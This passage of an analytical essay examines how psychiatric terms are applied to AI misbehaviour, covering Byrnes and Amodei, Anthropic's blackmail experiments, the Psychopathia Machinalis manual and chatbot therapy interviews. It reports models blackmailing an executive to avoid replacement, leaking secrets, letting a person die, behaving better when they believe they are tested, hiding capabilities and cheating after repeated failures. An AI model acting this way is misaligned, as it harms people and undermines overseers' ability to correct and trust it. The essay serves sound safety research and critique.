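Amodei's main remedy is character training. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that describes a good character and explains the reasons for its values. Amodei thinks this carries over to new situations better than a list of rules. His other technical remedy is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could show whether the intended personality has taken hold. Conversations alone may not show this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity so that it treated a test as real. Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models and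 publish the problems they find, and wants laws that require this disclosure.

Different evidence would undermine each account. Amodei's would be hard to defend if models with very different characters all began to seek power in the same way, or if character training stopped working as models became more independent. He sets one fairly specific target, which is to train Claude during 2026 so that it almost never violates the spirit of its constitution.

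Good behaviour alone can't refute Byrnes, because a sociopath is also kind when it benefits them. A counterexample would be an AI that gets its abilities from search but still cares about people when it has nothing to gain. This would be hard to establish with behavioural tests, so Byrnes's critics also need interpretability.

### Replies to Byrnes

The best objections in the comments on Byrnes's essay question whether imitation and ruthless search are the only options. Victor Levoso pointed out that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models, and that the result might be an agent with humanlike goals because it started by imitating humans. People pursue goals and invent things without being ruthless. A model that imitated how people invent things might also pick up something like their social instincts.

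Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they would not develop new sciences the way humans have since the Stone Age. He argues that a model can imitate a person who has learned a branch of mathematics, but not the process of coming to understand a subject that nobody has written about. To make progress, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. He thinks such a method would amount to an objective, and that centuries of training on it would dilute whatever niceness the models had inherited from human text.

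Another commenter proposed continuing the character training throughout this process, much as people interpret new experiences through the values they already hold. Byrnes replied that character training works only while a model stays close to human writing. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would make it lie. As a model drifts from human text, its descriptions of good character may stop predicting good conduct. But this argument depends on the drift affecting everything equally. A model could learn centuries' worth of new geometry and still use "honest" as people do.

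Another objection is that secretly breaking rules is a poor strategy when opportunities are rare and the penalty is high, and developers can watch everything an AI does, look inside it and rerun the same situation many times. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. In his view, people find lying tiring only because they aren't sociopaths. He accepts that interpretability might make a difference, but expects it to reveal scheming that nobody knows how to remove.

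None of these replies shows that imitation and search can be combined safely at the level Byrnes has in mind, but they show how much his argument depends on the words "by default". On his own account, human beings are kind agents produced by search. His argument therefore establishes that nobody has a recipe for a kind superintelligence, but not that nobody will find one in time.

### How far language models still imitate

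Byrnes's exemption for language models depends on how they get their abilities, and companies now use much more reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers than they did in 2023. He defends the exemption in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He cites a guess that such training takes about 20% of the computing power, but says it could take more than half. He argues that reinforcement conveys much less information per hour of computing than imitation does, so even with half the computing power it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also notes that models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language, which reinforcement does little to encourage.

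Byrnes illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose imitation makes a model 10⁹⁷ times more likely to solve a problem than a random network would be, which brings its chance of success to 0.1%. Reinforcement then raises the chance to 90%. Measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance, the contributions are:

- imitation: log₂(10⁹⁷) ≈ 322 bits
- reinforcement: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

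By this measure, imitation accounted for 97% of the improvement, even though reinforcement turned an almost useless model into a reliable one. The 0.1% figure is based on experiments in which models without reinforcement could usually solve the same problems within 1,000 attempts. Byrnes admits that these experiments are old and did not use the strongest models.

A commenter objected that some bits of information matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has nothing to do with safety, the commenter argued, while a model's goals may take very little information to specify. Byrnes said he basically agreed. This is a serious problem for the exemption because "sociopath" describes what an agent cares about, and reinforcement could make a model ruthless even if it supplied hardly any of the model's knowledge.

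Mathematical results from 2026 bear on another part of the argument, the claim that imitators can't go far beyond human knowledge. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Models trained partly by reinforcement can therefore settle questions that human experts could not.

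Byrnes replies that experts could quickly understand the unit distance result with concepts they already had. He contrasts this with number theory, which people built up over 200 years, and with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours by playing against itself. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim much narrower than "imitators can't discover things". Models have settled more open problems since he wrote this. An AI proof would now count against him if mathematicians needed months to follow it because it introduced a new theory, especially if the model that wrote it still behaved well.

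The evidence on how models behave is mixed. Byrnes says that current models are ruthless "sometimes", as he would expect from a small amount of reinforcement learning. He contrasts them with Sydney, which he says had none and misbehaved in a very human way. But *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly. Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail with stories about admirable AIs also suggests that developers can add good behaviour as well as dilute it. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how fast reinforcement learning dilutes good behaviour.

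### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, the documentation released with Claude 4 described a case of blackmail by Claude, which attracted wide attention. A month later, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI that handles email at a fictional firm, and in the main version its instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that had different aims, and that Johnson was having an affair. They also implied that persuasion had failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. No instruction mentioned blackmail, but the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

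The researchers then removed either the assigned goal or the threat of replacement. In a separate scenario without any threat, a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential defence blueprints. The table gives results for seven of the models, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with goal and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal only |
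|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

When the researchers removed both the goal and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked the documents.

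Several of these results fit the description of a calculating sociopath. GPT-4.5 wrote that using Johnson's personal situation was the "best strategic move". Grok 3 Beta called the same option "risky and unethical" but also wrote that it might be the most effective. In a far more contrived scenario, seven of the ten models for which Anthropic reports results usually cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. GPT-4.1 fits the description best, since it blackmailed Johnson to protect its assigned goal but not merely to avoid replacement.

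Claude Opus 4 fits the "ruthless sociopath" model less well. It usually resorted to blackmail even when it had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same aims. A calculating agent would have done this only if survival were a separate goal. Claude's rate of leaking also varied from 2% to 84% across eight assigned goals. It understandably leaked least when its goal was to put ethical principles first, but it also leaked only 9% of the time when told to prioritise practical results.

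Some runs look more like instability. Models invented rules that permitted self-preservation, or insisted that nobody could verify the replacement's aims. Gemini 2.5 Flash once told every employee about the affair, which gave up the leverage it needed for blackmail. One might call some of this behavior paranoid in a person. But an unstable character should sometimes misbehave without provocation, and these models almost never did.

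On the role-play reading, the model continues a story in which an AI learns of an affair just before someone shuts it down. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use the affair because the story makes it prominent. The role-play reading explains why models from rival companies behaved similarly. It explains less well why GPT-4.1 stopped when it lost its assigned goal, since the affair and the shutdown were still in the story.

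Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This looks like scheming by a model that behaves well when observed. Role-play could also explain the difference, because a model that has just written "this is a test" is continuing a story about an AI being tested.

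Instructing Claude to consider whether the scenario was real or a test prevented most of the blackmail. Claude labeled the scenario "real" in 21.4% of runs, "test" in 64.8%, and neither in the rest. Even if it had blackmailed Johnson in every run where it gave neither label, the overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without that instruction.

A further experiment could separate the three readings by making it clear in the emails that Johnson can no longer stop the replacement. A calculating agent would then have no reason to threaten him. An unstable one might threaten him anyway, and so might a model completing a thriller, because a threat would fit the plot. If a model made no threat in this version but made one whenever it could work, Byrnes's vocabulary would describe it better than Amodei's.

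### Criticism of mental vocabulary in safety tests

Some critics think researchers have already chosen among these readings by describing their experiments in terms of goals, intentions and schemes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those earlier researchers recorded impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, without checking how often they would happen by chance.

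The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee called Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs demanding an orange. When Terrace analysed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. He also tested whether the animals produced signs almost at random until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, want researchers to use proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid mentalistic language that the evidence does not support. They take the risk of scheming seriously and think that weak methods will make it harder to assess. Their criticism applies only in part to the blackmail study, which had a control condition and openly described how the researchers shaped the prompts. But the study did not test a mundane explanation such as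 role-play as thoroughly as Terrace tested his.

In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) goes further and argues that the vocabulary influences the design of the test. Researchers gave the model a name, a job and a goal, closed off the harmless options, and then reported that an agent had chosen blackmail. Costa would describe the 96% as the probability of a certain kind of text following a certain story. In this view, the 16 models shared a tendency to continue a text coherently.

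This wording more accurately describes what Anthropic measured, and it discourages people from treating 96% as a general tendency to commit blackmail. The behavior can still cause harm, because if a company connects a model to its email, a coherent continuation of the story is a real threat sent to a real person.

Safety researchers have several replies. Anthropic says it was looking for failures on purpose so that developers could prevent them in practice. Amodei accepts that some tests "entrap" the model, but says ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He points out that Claude's wider misconduct after learning to cheat arose in Anthropic's real training environments. An online reply to Summerfield and colleagues added that researchers often can't predict how journalists will interpret a result, and that it isn't always fair to blame the researchers.

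Researchers can also define misconduct without referring to a mind. Costa notes that a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research explicitly defined "covert actions" without reference to the AI's intent. Yet its abstract described models as "intentionally" underperforming. Readers who see only the abstract would conclude that the models had intentions, which the experiment was not designed to show.

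### Removing the psychiatric words

Byrnes's argument would change little if "ruthless sociopath" were replaced with "an agent that searches for ways to reach its goal and has no concern for people". None of his reasons depends on facts about human sociopaths, and the title of his later essay doesn't use the word. The word does help readers understand that an AI could be kind for years and then stop when kindness no longer served its goals. But it also suggests a rare defect in an otherwise normal population, whereas Byrnes expects every superintelligence built this way to be ruthless. It also makes it easy for readers to apply his argument to chatbots, which he excludes.

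Amodei's general argument would also hold, since "coherent and destructive behaviour" covers everything he is worried about, but he would lose some useful detail. Lulla and colleagues' results suggest that traits that go together in people may also go together in models. A developer who calls a model "paranoid" rather than "misaligned" when it becomes unreasonably suspicious of its replacement might therefore think to check whether it also reads hostility into harmless messages from users.

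## Psychopathia Machinalis: a manual of 32 AI disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis*, published in August 2025 by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, AI researchers at two British universities, borrows the form of a psychiatric diagnostic manual, where Byrnes and Amodei borrowed only individual words. It describes 32 disorders of AI systems, each with a Latin name, symptoms and a prognosis. Watson and Hessami wanted developers, safety auditors and policymakers to have a shared vocabulary for persistent failures, as opposed to one-off errors.

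### Seven groups of disorders

Watson and Hessami sort the disorders into seven groups, which they call axes.

| Axis | What fails | Disorders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | knowing | 5 | Synthetic Confabulation: stating plausible falsehoods with confidence |
| Cognitive | thinking | 7 | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: getting stuck in needless loops of reasoning |
| Alignment | following human intent | 2 | Parasitic Hyperempathy: comforting the user at the expense of accuracy |
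| Ontological | representing itself | 7 | Existential Anxiety: expressing fear of shutdown |
| Tool and interface | acting on the world | 2 | Covert Capability Concealment: hiding what it can do |
| Memetic | resisting harmful ideas | 3 | Contagious Misalignment Syndrome: spreading misalignment to connected systems |
| Revaluation | keeping its values | 6 | Übermenschal Ascendancy: inventing new values and discarding human constraints |

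For each disorder, Psychopathia Machinalis also estimates the risk (from low to critical), how autonomous systems are when they become prone to it, what training encourages it and how it is likely to progress if nobody intervenes. It rates Parasitic Hyperempathy, for example, as low risk. This disorder arises when human feedback rewards niceness too much, and more balanced rewards should correct it. The full entries add diagnostic criteria and a comparable human condition.

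To choose the disorders, Watson and Hessami started with failures that researchers already recognised, such as hallucination and reward hacking. They then collected public reports of strange AI behaviour and looked for recurring patterns. A pattern qualified as a disorder if it was persistent, seriously impaired the system's function or alignment, and had a plausible, distinct cause specific to AI.

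The reports are a thin basis for 32 conditions. The paper lists one example of each, and eight of them involve Bing's chatbot. Roose's conversation alone illustrates three disorders: confusing role-play with reality, identifying too closely with a user, and doubting its own purpose. The example of Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which a system discards human constraints, is an AI agent doing tax research that decided to report its findings to the tax authorities. Watson and Hessami say these matches are illustrative, but this one is not close to fitting the description.

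### Why Watson and Hessami chose psychiatry

Engineers already analyse failures with tools such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the component failures that could have caused it. Watson and Hessami preferred psychopathology because it deals with lasting patterns of behaviour in a complex adaptive system, the brain, and connects diagnosis to treatment. They also argued that psychiatric language makes odd behaviour easier to understand, and that centuries of experience with disordered minds could help people anticipate new kinds of AI failure.

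"Psychopathia Machinalis" stresses throughout that its comparison with mental illness is an analogy. As far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer from mental illness, and the manual describes behaviour rather than inner experience. One passage goes slightly further, suggesting that the syndromes are "not merely metaphorical" and may correspond to breakdowns between parts of a model, but the paper does not test this claim about causes.

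The argument about anticipation is the most promising, because it could lead someone to run a test they would otherwise have missed. Watson and Hessami imagine one disorder leading to another. An AI wrongly connects its safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions and becomes averse to those questions. It then hides its ability to answer them, and finally decides that its own survival matters more than honesty. An auditor who found the aversion could check for the concealment, but nobody has reported seeing the whole sequence.

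Watson and Hessami's proposed treatments, or "therapeutic alignment", adapt five kinds of human psychotherapy. Their version of cognitive behavioural therapy involves detecting contradictions in a model's reasoning and fine-tuning the model on corrected versions. For psychodynamic therapy, they propose using interpretability tools to look for hidden goals. These are mostly existing engineering methods under new names, and Watson and Hessami leave testing them on specific disorders to future research. The reference they give for interpretability as a diagnostic tool is labelled "a placeholder".

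### The 2018 proposal

The idea of an AI psychiatry predates *Psychopathia Machinalis*. Ashrafian argued in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* that if machines could acquire minds, those minds might become dysfunctional. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy turned the question into a research programme in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018). They argued that AI systems were becoming too complex for engineers to verify mathematically. People who study human misconduct handle the similar complexity of the brain by working at several levels, from neuroscience to psychiatry and sociology.

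Behzadan and colleagues were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent might collect high rewards in a way that defeats its long-term objectives, which they compared to addiction. A run of extremely negative rewards might produce something like depression or post-traumatic stress. They called for software that detects abnormal behaviour, examinations resembling a psychiatric interview, and an AI counterpart of the DSM-5. Other researchers have since tried such examinations with chatbots.

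They suggested two treatments. In "correctional training", which they modelled on behavioural therapy, developers retrain the agent in controlled situations so that new experience makes up for the old. In the second, the counterpart of medication, developers manipulate the agent's reward signal from outside. They warned that even small corrections could have side effects, since deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory might make its behaviour worse.

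The 2018 paper reports no experiments, but it proposes a manual of AI disorders that researchers had verified experimentally, along with mathematical models to show how closely those disorders resembled human ones. Watson and Hessami, who do not cite the 2018 paper, produced their catalogue without experimental verification or mathematical models.

### One disorder with a known cause

Cross-Session Context Shunting is the manual's name for leaking data between different users' sessions. Watson and Hessami's example is from March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the cause.

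OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that its server did not have to consult the main database for every request. The server reached the cache through a pool of shared connections, and each connection went back into the pool after returning a reply. If someone cancelled a request after it was sent but before the reply came back, the next request to use that connection could receive the leftover reply. This usually produced an error, but if the data was of the expected type, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. On 20 March, OpenAI accidentally made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

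This is what an engineer would learn from the manual's summary tables and from OpenAI:

| | The manual | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | data passes between users' sessions | users saw others' chat titles and, in some cases, payment details |
| Location | systems that serve many users | connections managed by redis-py, an open-source library |
| Cause | "implementation bug" | a reply left behind by a cancelled request |
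| Remedy | a change to the architecture | a patch to the library, and a check that cached data belongs to the user asking for it |

The manual is accurate but too incomplete for an engineer to repair anything with it. It could also lead them to look for the fault in the language model, which was not at fault, because Watson and Hessami classify the disorder as epistemic, a failure in how an AI acquires and uses information. Their definition of a disorder excludes "simple bugs", so by that definition this one should not be in the manual.

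The manual works better when the cause lies in training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A diagnosis of Parasitic Hyperempathy would have led researchers to look at how training rewarded niceness, which is a sensible place to start, but so would the existing term, sycophancy.

### Symptoms and causes

Watson and Hessami say they classify failures by behaviour and leave technical causes to other frameworks. A jailbreak that produces the DAN character counts as Personality Inversion, and a Trojan attack, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model, might too. A developer would need to make the model more resistant to prompts in the first case and find the tampering in the second, so could not choose a response from the diagnosis alone. The DSM also defines disorders largely by their symptoms, but Watson and Hessami do not classify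 by behaviour consistently. They require each disorder to have a distinct cause and separate some similar disorders on that basis.

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a rival system that groups failures by cause. For example, a model that hallucinates because its training data contained errors needs different training, while one that hallucinates because its instructions pushed it to answer regardless of confidence needs different instructions. Jeong's reports therefore separate what a model does by default from what its instructions add, and include a section on alternative explanations.

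Identifying the causes is harder than making room for them on a form. Jeong grades the evidence for 20 cases on a four-level scale:

- Eight are anecdotal, and all of them come from one AI agent's reports about itself.
- Eleven have partial controls or come from published sources.
- One is a controlled experiment.
- None has been through independent replication.

In one anecdotal case, an agent reported that it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and asked no clarifying questions. Jeong calls this Clarification Aversion Syndrome and, relying partly on the agent's own account, attributes it to training that penalises visible uncertainty. In the controlled experiment, a model's cooperation rate in a simple game fell from about 95% to about 20% after it received competitive instructions. The experiment shows convincingly that the instructions caused the change, but Jeong's term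 for it, Shell-Induced Behavioral Override, explains no more than saying that the model followed its instructions.

Jeong also defends the medical approach more boldly than Watson and Hessami do. In a companion paper, *Model Medicine* (2026), Jeong calls the parallel a "structural isomorphism" rather than an analogy, because doctors and AI engineers both diagnose complex systems whose inner states they cannot observe directly. But a developer can retrain a model with one thing changed, whereas a doctor cannot copy a patient and raise the copy differently. Much of medicine's skill in reasoning from symptoms makes up for doctors' inability to run such experiments.

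### Would two people make the same diagnosis?

Watson and Hessami tested their categories on 12 colleagues, who read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, they gave the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. For one pair of self-described experts, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

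Here pₒ is how often the two raters agreed and pₑ is how often they would agree by guessing. The result was 0.70. If guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, the raters agreed on 16 of the 20 incidents.

These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because each person's own vote helps determine the most popular answer. Twelve people choosing at random among three options would match it about 48% of the time. Some descriptions also made the answer obvious. One ended with the statement that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options was "Lies about its own reasoning process".

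Someone using the manual would have to choose among 32 disorders, but the raters had only three options for the case in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler: an aversive reaction to a prompt, systematic pursuit of the opposite of its goals, or confident fabrication. They could not choose Parasymulaic Mimesis, the imitation of disturbed human behaviour, although the manual files the racist tweets of Microsoft's chatbot Tay under it. *Machine Mirages* (2025) recommends mathematical definitions tied to a system's measurable outputs, on the grounds that loose comparisons with human conditions invite ambiguity and anthropomorphism. Even perfect agreement would show only that people use the names in the same way, since everyone could agree on Cross-Session Context Shunting without knowing about the cancelled requests.

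### A preprint on two deficits of psychopathy

*Computational Dysfunction*, a January 2026 preprint, makes a more specific claim than the manual. It starts from findings that psychopaths can work out what other people think when it is useful but do not do so automatically, and that they learn poorly from punishment. It argues that language models have both deficits, because they consider human welfare only when prompted and repeat harmful behaviour despite penalties. It calls such failures "architecture driven disorders" that ordinary safety training only masks.

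Researchers could test this, since it implies that models should respond much less to penalties than to rewards. But the preprint reports no experiment or data of its own, although its abstract says that it demonstrates the connection. It mentions experiments by others and states that language models average about 73% on tests of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but gives no citation for either. GPT-4's psychopathy score was below the human average in the questionnaire study described earlier. The preprint's references include papers on 5G networks and the classification of environmental sounds. It offers almost no evidence for its hypothesis, yet it recommends requiring developers of mental health and companion systems to show an absence of pathological behaviour before release.

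*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) uses compulsive behaviour to show what better evidence would look like. An agent might keep working for a reward that has lost its value. If the cause is excessive habit, the problem should appear only after long training, the agent's knowledge of what its actions lead to should be intact, and blocking the pathway from cue to response should restore normal behaviour. If the cause is weak control by goals, the length of training should not matter, that knowledge should be impaired, and blocking the pathway should not help.

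A language model might produce signs of habit only because its training text describes habits. Blocking the pathway is a more informative test because it changes the mechanism without changing the text the model receives. To demonstrate psychopathy by this standard, researchers would have to do more than list behaviours that resemble it. They would have to find whatever a model uses to learn from penalties and show that altering it changes those behaviours.

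### What happened to the caveats

Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* kept the most important qualifications, quoting Watson and Hessami's phrase "analogical instrument" and calling the project partly speculative. It left out the small pilot study and the section on limitations. It also said that hallucination "is a result of a condition called synthetic confabulation", but the paper uses that term only as another name for hallucination. The article therefore treated a name as a cause, as in the claim that depression causes its own symptoms.

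The Argentine newspaper El Cronista kept fewer of the paper's caveats in its article *Científicos descubren que las IA pueden tener enfermedades mentales* ("Scientists discover that AIs can have mental illnesses"). It said that the paper had "demonstrated" that machines can develop an equivalent of human mental disorders, and omitted the statement that the comparison is not literal. It also said that the researchers had "observed" disorders setting off other disorders, when they had only imagined an example. Dataconomy wrote of a need to treat AI systems "not merely as tools but as complex cognitive entities". Watson and Hessami had limited their claims to behaviour, but names such as Existential Anxiety make that limit easy to forget.

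The manual has had more success with journalists than with the people it was meant for. No public example is known of an engineer, a standards body or an official using it to investigate an incident or write a rule, although a company could be using it privately. Jeong does not mention it when discussing related work in a paper with much the same purpose. When US attorneys general wrote to AI companies four months after the manual came out, the psychiatric term they used was the everyday word "delusional".

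## Language models in therapy sessions

In 2018, Behzadan and colleagues called for examinations of AI systems resembling psychiatric interviews. Two groups have since tried this on language models. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg found that chatbots described their training as a trauma, while a psychiatrist who interviewed one of Anthropic's models thought it was fairly healthy. Both relied mainly on what the models wrote about themselves. Language models learn from text that includes therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical questionnaires, so they can write like a therapy client even if they have no similar problems.

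### Chatbots as clients

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, questioned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for up to four weeks. They told each chatbot that it was the client and they were the therapist, then asked it questions written for human clients about their early years, relationships, failures and fears. They also offered reassurance, such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist", partly because they hoped to use the chatbot's apparent trust to jailbreak it later. Anthropic's Claude refused to play the client and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing.

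The other three chatbots then answered about 20 psychiatric and personality questionnaires, including one designed for new mothers. The researchers presented each questionnaire either one question at a time or all at once. These are some of the scores, with higher numbers meaning more symptoms:

| Chatbot | Questions | Anxiety (0–21) | Worry (16–80) | Trauma-related shame (0–72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
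| ChatGPT, standard thinking | one at a time | 7 | 47 | 1 |
| | all at once | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Expert | one at a time | 7 | 27 | 47 |
| | all at once | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | one at a time | 7 | 49 | 1 |
| | all at once | 16 | 76 | 49 |

By human standards, an anxiety score of 7 is mild and 16 is severe. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when given all of it at once, and then gave the healthiest possible answers. Gemini's scores went up instead. The table has only one score per setup, so chance may explain some of the differences, but a person's anxiety is unlikely to go from mild to severe just because all the questions are on one sheet. Khadangi and colleagues call the use of human cut-offs "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis".

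In the interviews, Gemini compared pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It called the human feedback used in post-training its "Strict Parents", and used the phrase "gaslighting on an industrial scale" for what testers did when they gained its trust and then tried to trick it. Grok wrote about "invisible walls" and a lingering caution left by fine-tuning. ChatGPT's answers were more guarded and dealt more with its users than with its training.

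Gemini's responses also included a claim to a "specific memory" of the "100 Billion Dollar Error", a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, made in a 2023 advertisement. The error was widely reported, so Gemini 3.0 could have learned about it from news coverage and described it in the first person because the interviewer had asked about its past.

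### What changed in the revised paper

In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Khadangi and colleagues argued that the answers "go beyond role-play" because Grok and Gemini each returned to the same few events across dozens of questions, these stories matched the questionnaire scores, and the three chatbots came across as different personalities. But a chatbot that has described a harsh childhood in one answer will probably mention it again in later ones, even if it is role-playing.

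The July 2026 version adds 525 sessions that test this objection and others. The researchers used five versions of the same three chatbots and counted 11 themes in the answers, such as shame, fear of replacement, and limits or constraints. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the themes came up 96% as often as in a continuous one. The stories therefore don't depend on a long conversation, although the themes became more frequent as a continuous conversation went on.

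In another experiment, the researchers banned words such as "training" and "developers". Explicit mentions of training fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers, but shame or punishment still appeared about as often, in 44% of answers. A company probably couldn't stop such confessions by filtering out certain words.

Interview style had the largest effect. The researchers asked the same questions in four styles, with 25 sessions for each, and ended every session with the GAD-7, a standard seven-question anxiety test.

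| Interview | Average anxiety score (0–21) | Sessions with moderate or severe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, supportive therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, with each answer restated less negatively | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | none |
| Interviewer who invited the model to deny having feelings | 0.00 | none |

The chatbots named the GAD-7 correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognising a test doesn't always lead to healthy answers, although the first version might suggest it does. The difference in answers came from the set-up, though it isn't clear which part. In the warm version, the model was a "client" and was promised safety and support, while in the neutral version it was a "respondent" and was told to avoid emotional reassurance.

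Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have a "stable alignment conflict schema", meaning a lasting tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and limits. In their view, the chatbots express this as shame and fear when the interviewer is warm, and as technical description when the interviewer is neutral.

The evidence for the stable part is weaker than it looks, because a plain factual answer can count towards it. A chatbot that writes "I was trained on text and I make mistakes" has mentioned training and limits. In the fourth interview style, the researchers asked for "functional constraints", and the models described them. The question that produced the most themes was about "the people who evaluate or rely on you". Every set-up also gave the chatbot its real product name. The persistent themes could therefore reflect only knowledge of how companies make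 chatbots. The distress that would justify a psychiatric term was much less persistent. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers when the researchers told the models to write in the third person and without emotion.

The researchers suggest giving a model a different identity as a control. If Gemini's answers still expressed more shame than the other models' answers after it was told it was an unknown chatbot from another company, its training would be a more likely cause than its knowledge of stories about Gemini.

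The paper's first version advised developers to stop mental-health chatbots from describing themselves in psychiatric language. The revision also recommends including long, warm conversations in safety tests, because an auditor with a neutral script would record almost no anxiety in a chatbot that might score 13 with a lonely user. This is good advice even if the whole effect is role-play. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown whether such confessions harm users.

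### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

The other assessment appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic had decided to give the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

An outside psychiatrist interviewed an early version of a language model for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach. In this kind of therapy, the therapist looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind behaviour, and encourages clients to say whatever comes to mind. The psychiatrist split the interviews into blocks of four to six hours, each made up of half-hour sessions held several times a week. The model had access to the text of the current block but not of earlier ones.

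The psychiatrist concluded that the model's personality was consistent with a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". In psychodynamic theory, "neurotic" is the healthiest of three levels, above borderline and psychotic. The model distinguished its own thoughts from external reality, controlled its impulses and showed no psychosis or antisocial behaviour. Its main concerns were being alone, lacking continuity, not knowing what it was, and having to perform to earn its worth. The psychiatrist predicted that it would work at a high level while "carrying internalized distress rooted in fear of failure".

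The psychiatrist also wrote 400 prompts meant to provoke psychological defences, such as denial, and 75 control prompts. Claude Mythos Preview responded defensively 2% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, another Claude model scored the answers, and it might miss habits it shares with the models it graded.

Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and says its implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict. The assessment used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the conversations, without assuming that the model works like a human mind. Its listed limitations are that the model has no ordinary life history and no memory between blocks.

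The company gives two reasons for studying a model's welfare. It is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences that matter morally, and thinks the possibility is worth investigating. It also thinks that distress could cause misaligned behaviour, whatever the answer to the moral question.

Measurements inside the model give the best support for this practical reason. In one test, a software tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the fault. The activity that represents desperation gradually rose as the model tried stranger and stranger methods. In other tests, the same activity rose after repeated failures and dropped once the model cheated. Engineers could use these measurements to find badly designed tasks or predict cheating without deciding whether the model feels desperate.

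Self-reports are harder to use. In 83% of a separate set of automated interviews, Claude Mythos Preview warned that its answers might be unreliable because they came from its training. Anthropic shares this concern. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that conducted 259 interviews of its own, found that the model's descriptions of itself closely matched the section on Claude's nature in Anthropic's constitution. It also found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks poorly predicted which ones it chose.

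### Telling a state from a familiar story

Marc-André Schulz and Pauline Scheuber propose a way to judge such claims in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, published in November 2026. They set three criteria for saying that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process:

1. Something in the machine's history caused the state. An identical copy without that history should not have it.
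2. No explanation that lacks a process shared with people accounts for the change.
3. The state fits one theory of the human process and does not fit its rivals.

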